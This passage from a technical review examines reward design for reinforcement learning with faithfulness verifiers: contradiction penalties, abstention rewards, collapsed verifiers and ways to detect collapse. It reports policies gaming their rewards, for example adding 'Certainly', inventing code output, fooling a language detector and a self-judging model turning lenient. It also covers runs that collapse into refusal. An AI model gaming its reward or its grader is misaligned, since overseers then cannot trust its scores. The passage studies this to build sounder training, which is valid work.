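which is positive only if P(entailed) is greater than λ × P(contradicted). A claim with a 45% chance of an entailed verdict, 20% of neutral and 35% of contradicted has an expected score of +0.10 at λ = 1 and about −0.08 at λ = 1.5. If we leave out neutral verdicts, the entailed share of the rest must exceed λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% at λ = 1, 60% at λ = 1.5 and 75% at λ = 3. These are chances of getting a label from the verifier, so they match the truth only as well as the verifier does.

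The same arithmetic explains why models guess. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, credit this argument to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) and use it to explain why training on accuracy alone encourages models to make things up. If a wrong answer instead earns −λ, guessing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A designer who wants answers only when the model is at least 75% likely to be right would set λ to 3.

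The threshold is different in the medical system because φ is an average over claims. An extra claim raises φ only if its expected score is above the current average. If an answer has φ = 0.5, adding a claim with an expected score of 0.45 lowers φ, even though it would raise a sum of the scores.

### Why a larger penalty does not cure collapse

The medical system already scored contradictions at −1.5 when its verifier collapsed, so the penalty did not prevent the failure. The spread of a single claim's score shows why. If e is the share of claims labelled entailed and c the share labelled contradicted, the variance at full confidence is

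e + λ²c − (e − λc)²

The table gives the standard deviation for several cases. The 97% neutral share matches the collapsed verifier and the 54% entailed share matches the classifier, but the other shares are illustrative.

| Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted | λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 2% | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 97% | 2% | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 97% | 2% | 4.65 | 0.66 |
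| 3% | 97% | 0% | Any | 0.17 |
| 54% | 41% | 5% | 1.5 | 0.66 |

Raising the contradiction penalty λ from 1 to 1.5 barely helps, and λ has no effect when no claims are labelled contradicted. A penalty of 4.65 gives the collapsed verifier the same reward spread as the working one, but nearly all of that spread comes from 2% of the claims. If the labels on those claims are unrelated to the evidence, the larger penalty only amplifies noise.

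GRPO also removes much of the effect of λ. Suppose four answers have the same base reward and five claims each, and the verifier labels one claim in one answer contradicted and every other claim neutral. The answer with the contradicted claim gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each, whether λ is 0.1 or 1.5. This is because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty.

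The penalty does matter when the base rewards differ. Suppose A and B have base rewards of 0.6, C and D have 0.4, and A receives the only contradicted label. At λ = 1, A's advantage is +0.12. At λ = 1.5, it is −0.42, so training discourages one of the two answers that best match the reference. This is the intended result only if the evidence actually contradicts A.

### What −1.5 does to a correct answer

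Ji and colleagues write that full contradiction reduces a correct answer's reward to zero, but this is true only if the program clips φ at their stated minimum of −1. Without clipping, an answer that matches the reference perfectly but has only contradicted claims gets −0.5, while a completely wrong answer gets 0. This could happen when the retriever returns an outdated textbook that contradicts the physician's answer.

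Without clipping, the reward turns negative when more than two-thirds of the claims are contradicted and the rest are neutral. Ji and colleagues give −1.5 as the lowest possible reward, but the formula can't produce a reward below −0.5 with clipping or below −1 without it.

### Abstaining as the middle outcome

*TruthRL* gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for "I don't know", with another language model judging whether the answer is correct. The policy can therefore choose to get zero by saying "I don't know". In the medical system, a claim gets zero because of the verifier's verdict, which may have nothing to do with what the policy wrote.

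Wei and colleagues compare this three-valued reward with a two-valued one that gives −1 to anything except a correct answer. In a group of one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the two-valued reward gives both −1, so both advantages are zero. The three-valued reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstention no longer has the highest reward, and training favours the correct answer.

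They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the input. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-valued reward produced more correct answers (60.3%) but also more wrong ones (39.5%), and the policy almost never abstained.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5. Changing the abstention reward is equivalent to changing λ, because GRPO's advantages stay the same when every reward is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. If the reward for abstaining is a, a correct answer scores 1 − a more than abstaining and a wrong answer scores 1 + a less, so λ = (1 + a)/(1 − a).

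| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Accuracy needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results change in the direction expected from the threshold. Raising λ from 1 to 3 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points, but it also reduced correct answers by 6.1 points. The trade is worthwhile only for someone who considers a wrong answer at least 1.7 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

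Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining. But their main measure, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, also counts abstentions as zero. If each abstention counted as half a correct answer, the policy trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 and the policy trained with zero would score 49.2. The best λ therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, which the training results cannot determine.

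None of this would fix a faithfulness verifier that labels nearly every claim neutral. The three-valued reward works because the judge can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and admissions of ignorance are easy to recognise. The collapsed verifier would give confident, unsupported claims the same zero reward as abstentions.

### Neutral sentences in a chain of reasoning

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, score each sentence of a policy's reasoning against Wikipedia passages. An entailed sentence earns +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1. They expect neutral verdicts on sentences such as "Wait", which make no factual claim. Their program averages the scores and adds the result to a reward of 1 for a correct final answer or 0 for a wrong one.

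Their method, FSPO, then adjusts the advantage of each sentence. If the whole answer has a positive advantage, FSPO flips the sign for contradicted sentences. If the answer has a negative advantage, it flips the sign for entailed ones. Neutral sentences keep the answer's advantage. In an answer with an advantage of +1, for example, entailed and neutral sentences get +1 and contradicted ones get −1.

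If the verifier labelled every sentence neutral, FSPO would reduce to ordinary GRPO on the correctness of the final answer, and the faithfulness signal would be lost, as in the medical system. Labelling every sentence entailed would do more damage. That constant verdict is harmless under plain GRPO, but in FSPO the sign change would turn all the negative advantages positive, so training would reinforce right and wrong answers alike.

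Li and Ng argue that a contradicted or entailed sentence always receives a non-zero advantage, even in a wrong answer. Their formula has an exception, since an advantage of zero stays zero. If every answer in a group is wrong and each has one entailed and one contradicted sentence, all rewards are zero and no sentence gets a signal from the verifier.

In the paper's comparison, FSPO did better on mathematics and on recognising false answers than GRPO with the answer reward alone. It also did better than GRPO with the averaged sentence scores but no sign change. This supports assigning credit to individual sentences. The comparison did not vary the penalty, so it does not show whether contradictions should be penalised more heavily.

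### Checking whether "unknown" is right

With a fixed score for neutral, a correct neutral verdict gets the same score as a mistaken one. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this on logic problems whose right answer is True, False or Unknown. For each problem, the policy writes separate arguments that the statement is true, that it is false, and that the premises don't settle it, then picks one of the three answers.

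Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies the proofs in the first two lines of reasoning. The third has no proof to check, since failing to find a proof does not show that none exists. Its reward depends on whether its conclusion agrees with the known answer and with the rest of the response. The final answer earns its correctness reward only if it matches the known answer, so a policy that always answered Unknown would earn that reward only when Unknown is correct.

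Qwen3-8B averaged 93.67% accuracy after training with separate rewards for the three lines of reasoning, compared with 92.70% after GRPO on the final answer and format. Chen and colleagues did not test the reward for Unknown separately. Their control with random rewards is more relevant to collapsed verifiers. It raised accuracy from 90.00% before reinforcement learning to 91.94%, which is most of GRPO's 2.70-point gain, so a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a reward works.

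Checking neutral verdicts this way requires a known label for every claim. A logic dataset comes with these labels, but a medical policy writes new claims in every rollout, so someone would have to judge each one against the evidence, which is the verifier's job.

### A penalty on neutral itself

If the verifier labels too many claims neutral, a designer might try giving neutral a negative score. Whether this changes anything depends on how the program combines the claims' scores. Suppose the verifier labels every claim neutral with full confidence, and one answer has three claims and another has eight.

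| Scoring rule | φ with 3 claims | φ with 8 claims | What the policy learns from φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, neutral = 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean, neutral = −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | Nothing |
| Sum, neutral = 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Sum, neutral = −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | To make fewer claims |

If φ is the mean of the claim scores, the penalty on neutral claims lowers every answer's φ by the same amount, and GRPO cancels it. If φ is their sum, it varies again, but only with the number of claims, so the policy learns to say less. A developer who looked only at the reward's variance might think the penalty had fixed the verifier.

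The verifier's confidence can add some information. If the score for a neutral claim is −0.1 times the confidence, a claim with a neutral probability of 0.60 gets −0.06 and one with 0.95 gets about −0.10. The first claim scores higher, which is right if most of the remaining probability is on "entailed". But it would score just as high if that probability were on "contradicted", so rewarding the entailment probability directly is safer.

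Even with a working verifier, taking the mean of the claim scores lets a neutral claim raise or lower φ, depending on the rest of the answer. Two entailed and two neutral claims give φ = 0.5, and deleting the neutral ones raises it to 1. A single contradicted claim at λ = 1.5 gives φ = −1.5, and adding four neutral claims raises it to −0.3. A policy can therefore dilute the penalty for a contradiction by adding vague remarks. Summing the scores removes this incentive because neutral claims add nothing to the total, but it rewards a policy for adding easy, well-supported claims that do not help the reader.

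*Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) penalises both neutral and contradicted sentences. For each sentence, the program computes a weighted sum of the three NLI probabilities against each evidence passage and keeps the highest. The system uses these scores to choose between candidate answers at inference time and does not train the policy on them.

Keeping the highest total weakens the penalty for contradiction. Suppose the weights are +1 for entailed, −0.2 for neutral and −2 for contradicted. If one passage clearly contradicts a sentence and another is irrelevant to it, the totals are −2 and −0.2, and the program keeps −0.2. The full penalty applies only if every passage contradicts the sentence. The rule in *EvidenceRL*, which keeps the score furthest from zero, would keep −2 in this example.

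A prompt that discourages neutral labels, such as the one Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, can restore variation in the reward because it changes which labels the verifier assigns, which a negative score does not do.

### When penalties lead to refusal

A policy can avoid penalties for errors by not answering. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show that abstaining earns more on average once λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering correctly. This is because answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Above that threshold, the expected update favours abstentions in any group that contains both answers and abstentions.

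They tested this on grade-school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so its threshold is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. The payoff ratios they report correspond to penalties of about 3 and 9. With the penalty of 9, the policy collapsed into refusal in both runs, answering at most 3% of new problems by the end. It kept answering in the only run with the penalty of 3, even though that is also above the threshold.

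Bottman and Oblomkov explain such survivals as a race between rising accuracy and falling attempts. At λ = 3, answering has a positive expected reward once accuracy passes 75%. Training raises accuracy as long as the policy still attempts the problems, but it also makes attempts rarer. The policy keeps answering if its accuracy passes 75% before the attempts stop. Otherwise it can't improve, because it has no attempts left to learn from.

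The best evidence for the race comes from experiments on logic problems. One verdict received a fixed reward without proof, while the other received a larger reward but needed a justification that a program could check. The experiments compared this scheme with a lottery that rewarded the second verdict at random, at the policy's initial success rate. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed into the unproved verdict, but five of the nine runs with real checking did not. The experiments did not include a lottery for abstention.

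If a collapsed verifier occasionally labels claims contradicted at random, the policy can't improve its chances by making better-supported claims. With 1% entailed and 2% contradicted verdicts, a claim's expected score is negative for any penalty weight λ above 0.5. If the reward is the sum of the claim scores, the policy can then improve its expected reward only by making fewer claims. Averaging the scores removes this pressure, because the expected reward no longer depends on the number of claims.

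In the medical system, the base reward also discourages refusal, though not by much. A refusal of at least 80 characters that shares no words with the reference has a base reward of about 0.17, the same as the Chinese answers, while an answer with a word overlap of 0.2 has about 0.22. If that answer has five claims, one contradicted and four neutral, its reward at full confidence is 0.173 at λ = 1 and 0.152 at λ = 1.5. The refusal gets 0.167 if its sentences are all neutral, so raising λ from 1 to 1.5 makes refusing the better choice. Ji and colleagues do not report refusal among the shortcuts, however. With a verifier that labels 54% of claims entailed and 5% contradicted, the average claim adds to the reward until λ reaches 10.8.

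Refusal can be appropriate when a model would usually answer wrongly. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen2.5-7B without retrieval answered 76.7% wrongly and 7.9% correctly. After training with *TruthRL*, it abstained on about 91%, and wrong answers fell to 5.3%. Correct answers also fell by more than half, to 3.6%.

Fine-tuning can also make a model abstain too often, even without penalties. Wei and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on examples that taught it to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed. It abstained on 91.3% of grade-school mathematics problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before fine-tuning. The policy trained with the three-valued reward abstained on only 2.7% of the same problems.

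Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with generous payoffs and making them stricter once the policy has improved. For abstention, this would mean starting with a small λ and raising it only after accuracy exceeds λ/(1 + λ). On their harder set of logic problems, policies trained on this schedule gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time in three runs. Policies trained at the stricter payoff from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and they note that dividing shifts the threshold, so a developer using the medical system's version would have to measure the threshold again.

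## Verifiers that fail everything or pass everything

A reward can also become nearly constant because the grader rejects or accepts almost every answer. Two papers from 2026 describe these failures, but the first paper's explanation does not fit its own numbers.

### A reward that most responses failed

In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to check claims against source documents. The model is both the policy and the verifier, and its reward depends on whether its verdict matches a known label. It labels each claim "Attributable" or "Not Attributable", and the second label covers both neutral and contradicted claims.

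The model also has to write out its reasoning. For the claim "60% of participants significantly improved" and the source "60% of subjects showed improvement", the trained model matches the percentages but finds no support in the source for "significantly". It labels the claim Not Attributable, gives a confidence level, names the type of error and suggests deleting the word.

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 4,992 examples that GPT-4o-mini had annotated. They then used GRPO with groups of eight and a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong label or a response that the program could not parse. After 350 steps, F1 was still below 65, compared with 64.9 before, and about 28% of responses still had format errors.

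They argue that training stalls because most responses in a group score 0, so the rewards hardly differ and the advantages shrink towards zero. This does not explain a stall at the start of training, because the success rate they report is 37%. At that rate, the chance that all eight rewards are the same is 0.63⁸ + 0.37⁸, or about 2.5%. In a typical group, three responses succeed and get advantages of +1.29, while the other five get −0.77. The explanation would be right if success were rare. At a success rate of 1%, for example, all eight responses fail in 92% of groups.

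The logged advantages seem to be better evidence, but they are also hard to accept. Yuan and colleagues report a range of −0.15 to +0.12 at the start and −0.05 to +0.04 at step 350. A group that mixes zeros and ones cannot produce only such small values, because dividing by the standard deviation always leaves at least one advantage with a magnitude of about 0.9 or more. For one of their examples, a group with six 0s and two 1s, they report a spread of about ±0.04, but the advantages should be −0.58 and +1.73.

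The logged figures could be averages over many groups, in which case they would not show that the gradient had vanished. A fault that shrank the advantages in the binary run would explain both the small values and the lack of learning. The stall may well be real, but its cause is uncertain.

### What the five-part reward changed

Yuan and colleagues replaced the binary reward with

R = 0.10 × format + 0.30 × alignment + 0.30 × reasoning + 0.15 × label + 0.15 × diagnosis + confidence term

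The alignment term scores the matches between phrases in the claim and the source, and the diagnosis term scores the error type and suggested correction. The confidence term adds 0.15 times the stated confidence if the label is right and subtracts 0.10 times the stated confidence if the label is wrong.

| Response | Binary reward | Five-part reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, good reasoning | 1 | about 1.13 |
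| Wrong label, good reasoning | 0 | about 0.63 |
| Right label, poor reasoning | 1 | about 0.28 |
| Unparseable | 0 | 0 |

With this reward, F1 rose from 64.9 to 69.0 over about 350 steps, and every response had a valid format. GPT-4o-mini scored 69.8 on the same test without being trained for it.

This reward judges reasoning by its format. A phrase match earns full marks if its fields are filled in, have a permitted status and are of reasonable length. The program never checks whether the quoted phrase appears in the source. The reasoning score works the same way, so the final alignment score of 0.997 shows that the model fills in the fields acceptably, but not that it reads the evidence correctly.

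The training record also weakens the case against binary rewards. Format and alignment scores were almost perfect by about step 150, so they could no longer separate the responses in a group, but F1 kept rising until step 350. During those 200 steps, rewards differed mainly in the label, diagnosis and confidence parts, which depend largely on whether the label is right. A mostly right-or-wrong signal was therefore enough to keep improving F1 once the model had learned the format.

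The confidence term rewards overconfidence, which would matter if this model supplied a reward like the medical system's, where φ multiplies each verdict by its confidence. Claiming full confidence maximizes expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 40%, the break-even point at which 0.15 × 0.4 equals 0.10 × 0.6. A model that learned this would state a confidence near 1 for almost every verdict.

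### Keeping a trained verifier from favouring one label

The trained model also became more likely to reject supported claims. It labelled 35.9% of them Not Attributable, up from 31.8%, while the share of unsupported claims it accepted fell from 38.5% to 25.4%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the diagnosis score. If the model wrongly rejects a supported claim and names an error, it still gets 0.3 for diagnosis, but if it wrongly accepts an unsupported claim, it gets 0. At a confidence of 0.85, rejecting a claim has the higher expected reward unless the claim is more than about 52% likely to be supported. This bias is small, so there may be other causes.

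They suggest normalising the reward separately for each label but did not test it. A related remedy is to give rarer labels more weight. Suppose 80% of the training claims are supported and a correct verdict has a reward of 1. A verifier that always answers "supported" averages 0.8, while one that reads the evidence and is right on 75% of supported claims and 75% of unsupported ones averages 0.75. If the reward for a correct verdict is instead 0.625 on supported claims and 2.5 on unsupported ones, the constant verifier averages 0.5 and the one that reads the evidence still averages 0.75.

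The program has to multiply the advantages by these weights after GRPO normalises them. All the responses in a group judge the same claim and so share a weight, which normalisation would cancel if the program applied it to the rewards.

Label weights could help a verifier trained on mostly neutral examples. They might help the fine-tuned Meditron in *MedRAGChecker*, which was reliable mainly on neutral claims. They would not help the Meditron that collapsed in the medical system if it was never trained on labelled claims, as appears to be the case. Weights also cannot, on their own, teach a verifier to tell supported claims from unsupported ones.

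### A model that approved its own answers

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, describe a verifier that drifts towards accepting everything. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions with several requirements. DeepSeek-R1 turned each instruction into a checklist of yes/no questions, and a verifier answered each question about Command R7B's response. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of "yes" answers. If the instruction is to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3.

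IFEval is a set of instructions whose requirements a program can check. The policy's IFEval score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a separate 20-billion-parameter verifier, and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. But when the policy judged its own responses, its score fell to 55.1% by step 400, even though the measured reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse and give two mechanisms for it.

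A model that checks its own responses has the same blind spots when checking as when writing. If it miscounts bullet points, it may write four and then count three when it checks them. Because the same parameters write and judge the response, training can also raise the reward by making the judging more lenient, and the objective does not favour better writing over this. For example, if the model stops detecting the word "travel", a response that used to earn 2/3 earns 1.

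Once the verifier answers yes to everything, the policy has nothing left to learn from, because the checklist is its only source of reward. The medical system, by contrast, also has a base reward.

Another of their experiments helps separate the two mechanisms. It used the starting model as a fixed verifier, which had the policy's initial blind spots but could not become more lenient. After 200 steps, the policy scored 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. Shared blind spots seem to have prevented improvement here, while the large decline probably required the verifier to change during training. Neither mechanism explains the neutral collapse, because Meditron was a separate model whose parameters did not change with the policy's.

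### How Soft-SVeRL resists the drift

Dash and colleagues take several votes from the verifier on each checklist question, which makes the reward less noisy. They also train the model as a verifier on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. With eight votes, a recent response becomes a positive example for a question if it gets six or more "yes" votes, and a negative example if it gets three or fewer. They discard cases with four or five.

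Finally, they penalise "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one checklist question. This directly opposes updates that make the verifier more lenient.

| Setup, after 100 steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.89% |
| Known labels, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Known labels, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Known labels and recent responses, three votes | 76.27% |
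| Known labels and recent responses, eight votes | 77.02% |

The gains are much smaller than with a separate verifier. The runs also lasted only 100 steps, so they do not show whether the remedy would still work at step 400, by which point the unprotected run had lost 19 points.

The penalty would probably not fix a model that had already collapsed. If the verifier answers yes to every question, no response counts as a failure and the penalty never applies. Every recent response would also become a positive example, which would reinforce the tendency to answer yes. Only the examples with known labels would still counteract this.

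### Whether a cheap verifier is good enough

These failures seem to conflict with evidence that training still works with poor verifiers. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions from HealthBench. They also trained the largest on legal and financial questions from PRBench. Each question has a list of weighted criteria, and the verifier decides which ones an answer meets. They screened 52 models as verifiers and used 12 of them in training. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained policies.

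Gemma 4 26B was among the best verifiers for the 8-billion-parameter policy. Policies trained with it scored on average only 0.010 below the best result in each comparison, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading with it cost 98.8% less than with the expensive models. Picking the cheapest verifier with at least 80% accuracy cut the cost by 99.7% and achieved 82% of the improvement, but only 46% on the mixed set of HealthBench questions.

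A verifier's agreement with the expensive models did not reliably predict training results. On the hard HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76, but the policy trained with Gemma scored 0.34, while the one trained with Qwen3 8B scored below its untrained baseline. Training with LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of only 0.54, improved the largest policy on these questions but made the smallest one worse.

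The study therefore supports using only some inexpensive verifiers. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, did not repeat runs with controlled seeds, and did not specifically test biases that a policy could exploit.

F1 can also make a useless verifier look acceptable. If answers meet half of the criteria, a verifier that marks every criterion as met has an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than LFM2's, even though the policy could learn nothing from it.

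### Why random errors leave a signal

A verifier can make many mistakes and still give good answers a higher average reward than bad ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, express this difference as

J = 1 − (share of bad answers accepted) − (share of good answers rejected)

| Verifier | Average reward, good answers | Average reward, bad answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|
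| Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong at random 40% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Accepts 3% of answers at random | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 40% random errors, many individual updates are in the wrong direction, but over thousands of groups the errors largely cancel and the difference of 0.2 remains. A verifier that always gives the same verdict leaves no difference to recover, however long training runs. The verifier that accepts 3% of claims at random resembles one that labels 97% of claims neutral and assigns the other labels without regard to the evidence.

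Experiments by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, fit this account. When Lv's team inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. The model did not learn when they inverted the rewards for half of the questions, which makes J zero.

J is an incomplete guide, however. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were inverted, although J was still 0.4. In separate code-generation experiments in the survey, accepting bad answers did more damage than rejecting good ones at the same J.

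A developer who knows the verifier's error rates can correct the rewards for random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) subtracts the share of bad answers accepted from each reward and divides the result by J. If the verifier accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. On a set of mathematics benchmarks, policies trained with this correction came close to those trained on clean rewards. The correction can't be computed for a verifier that gives every answer the same verdict, because J is then zero.

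A policy can sometimes improve when the reward is random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the gains come from a side effect of the training algorithm, test questions in the model's earlier training data, or something else. Random rewards differ within a group, unlike a constant reward.

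### Errors that the policy can learn to use

Real verifiers often make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, and these errors do not cancel out. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors using sums like "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756", for which a program can compute the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with four answers per question. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an accurate verifier. The researchers then added one kind of error at a time to the verifier.

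| Error in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, mostly a similar final score |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower learning, but the policy recovers |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Score stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Score stops rising too early |
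| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Score falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the accurate verifier. With "Certainly", the policy added the word to mostly correct reasoning. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output, so training reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers.

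The total number of verifier errors did not predict how much they harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted numbers so that it lay only above or only below the right answer. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, probably because training pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Always-yes collapse can also happen with a separate, fixed verifier. In the case of the nearly correct numbers, the verifier at first accepted some answers and rejected others. By about step 50, the policy had learned to give numbers close enough to pass, so the verifier accepted nearly every answer and little signal remained.

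In the English case, by contrast, the policy recovered even though the verifier rejected nearly every answer at first. The rare rewards went to correct answers that the language detector classified as non-English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that fooled the detector. An almost constant verifier can still train the policy if its exceptions depend on the right answer and the policy can find them. Nobody has shown that Meditron's few exceptions depended on the evidence.

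If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, the policy has no accepted answers to find. Egashira and colleagues point out that training on that subject then gives no useful signal.

These results are compatible with those of Plesner and colleagues. Gemma 4 26B made mistakes, but its verdicts still favoured better answers often enough to train a good policy. Egashira and colleagues built verifiers whose mistakes followed simple rules, and arithmetic let them measure the harm exactly. Whether a verifier that takes little compute is safe depends on the kind of mistakes it makes on the policy's own answers, which can change as the policy learns.

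Egashira and colleagues also tried using the accurate verifier on some steps and the faulty one on the rest. When the faulty verifier alone had only made the score level off, using the accurate one on one step in ten restored most of the learning. The faulty verifier accepted nearly everything by then, so its steps contributed little. In the "python" case, preventing collapse required using the accurate verifier on every second step.

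A developer could use a better judge in the same way to supplement a verifier that labels everything neutral. In the medical system, though, the base reward would still train the policy during steps without the better judge.

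## How to detect collapse during training

A developer who watches only the total reward will probably miss a collapsed verifier, because the base reward still varies and can rise. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that GRPO's advantage correlates more strongly with the reward components that vary more. In its toy example, two components have variances of 1 and 5. If they are independent and the total reward is their sum, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.41 and 0.91.

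Waiting for the verifier's reward to settle does not help either. Ji and colleagues trained most of their policies until the verifier reward and the answer length stabilised, typically after 150–200 steps. A collapsed verifier's reward is stable from the start because it is always close to zero.

In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) advises checking the variance within groups if the reward is zero, and checking each reward component separately if the reward rises while test scores fall. A run with a collapsed verifier may show neither symptom. In the medical study, the base reward kept the total reward above zero, and the trained policy's BERTScore improved.

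### High accuracy on a single answer

Verifier accuracy can mislead too. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 candidate verifiers by comparing their verdicts on medical answers with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3 235B A22B Thinking tops the results with 100% accuracy, precision, recall and Cohen's kappa, but it failed to give an answer within three attempts on 99.1% of the criteria. The published percentages fit a set of 110 criteria, so the model answered only one. Kappa is undefined for a single item, because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%.

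Plesner and colleagues warn readers not to compare this row with the others, and they did not train with the model. Its failures were missing answers rather than neutral verdicts, but a developer can make the same mistake by measuring accuracy only on claims the verifier labels entailed or contradicted. A verifier that labels 97 of 100 claims neutral and gets the other three right would score 100% by this measure.

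The training log needs a separate count of the verifier's missing answers, because a program that gives them zero reward makes them look like neutral verdicts. Of the 12 verifiers that Plesner and colleagues chose for training, Qwen3 8B had the most missing answers, at 8.2%. It was also the only one whose policies fell below their untrained baselines at all three sizes. The cause of that drop is unknown and may be unrelated to the missing answers.

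A verifier that always answers neutral would score only 33% on a test with equal numbers of the three labels, so measuring accuracy over every item would expose it. But accuracy on the test may not carry over to the claims and evidence used in training. For example, a verifier can do well on single-sentence premises and fail on five joined passages. Its accuracy can also change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once a stronger model was writing them.

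### Verdict shares and the spread of φ

The easiest check is to count the verdicts on fresh rollouts, which the verifier has already produced. The log should also keep each claim, the exact evidence text that the verifier received, and the probabilities of the three labels. A developer can run this check before the first update. Meditron's parameters did not change during training, so 200 claims from the untrained policy would probably have exposed the problem. If 97% of claims are neutral, the standard error for 200 claims is about one percentage point, or somewhat more because claims from the same answer tend to be similar.

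Verdict shares do not explain why a verifier keeps answering neutral. They also miss a verifier that gives varied verdicts across questions but the same verdict to every answer within a group. Detecting that requires the spread of φ within each group, separate from the rest of the reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a suitable measure for any reward R:

η_R = the share of questions whose sampled answers have a reward variance above zero

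With R set to φ, this is the share of groups in which the verifier gives answers different scores. It can be high just because of stray labels, which in the earlier calculation made φ vary in 46% of groups even with 97% of claims labeled neutral. The average standard deviation of φ within a group is more informative. In the same groups, it is about 0.06 if the verifier labels 1% of claims entailed and 2% contradicted at random, compared with about 0.23 for a verifier that labels 54% entailed, 41% neutral and 5% contradicted.

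*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) also measures each reward component's spread within groups and gives more weight to components that separate the candidates well. It uses the Hoyer sparsity index, which is 0 when all the values are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. If the index were applied directly to φ, it would be 1 for a group with a single stray label, so the standard deviation is a better choice here.

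For a more direct test, the developer can use the same log to compute each group's advantages twice, once as usual and once with φ set to zero for every answer. The difference shows how much the verifier changes the update.

The difference can be small even when the verifier works, because all the answers to a question may be equally well supported. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with equal rewards are common even with a correct verifier. Random labels also change the advantages, so a large difference does not prove that the verifier works.

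### Known pairs and a second judge

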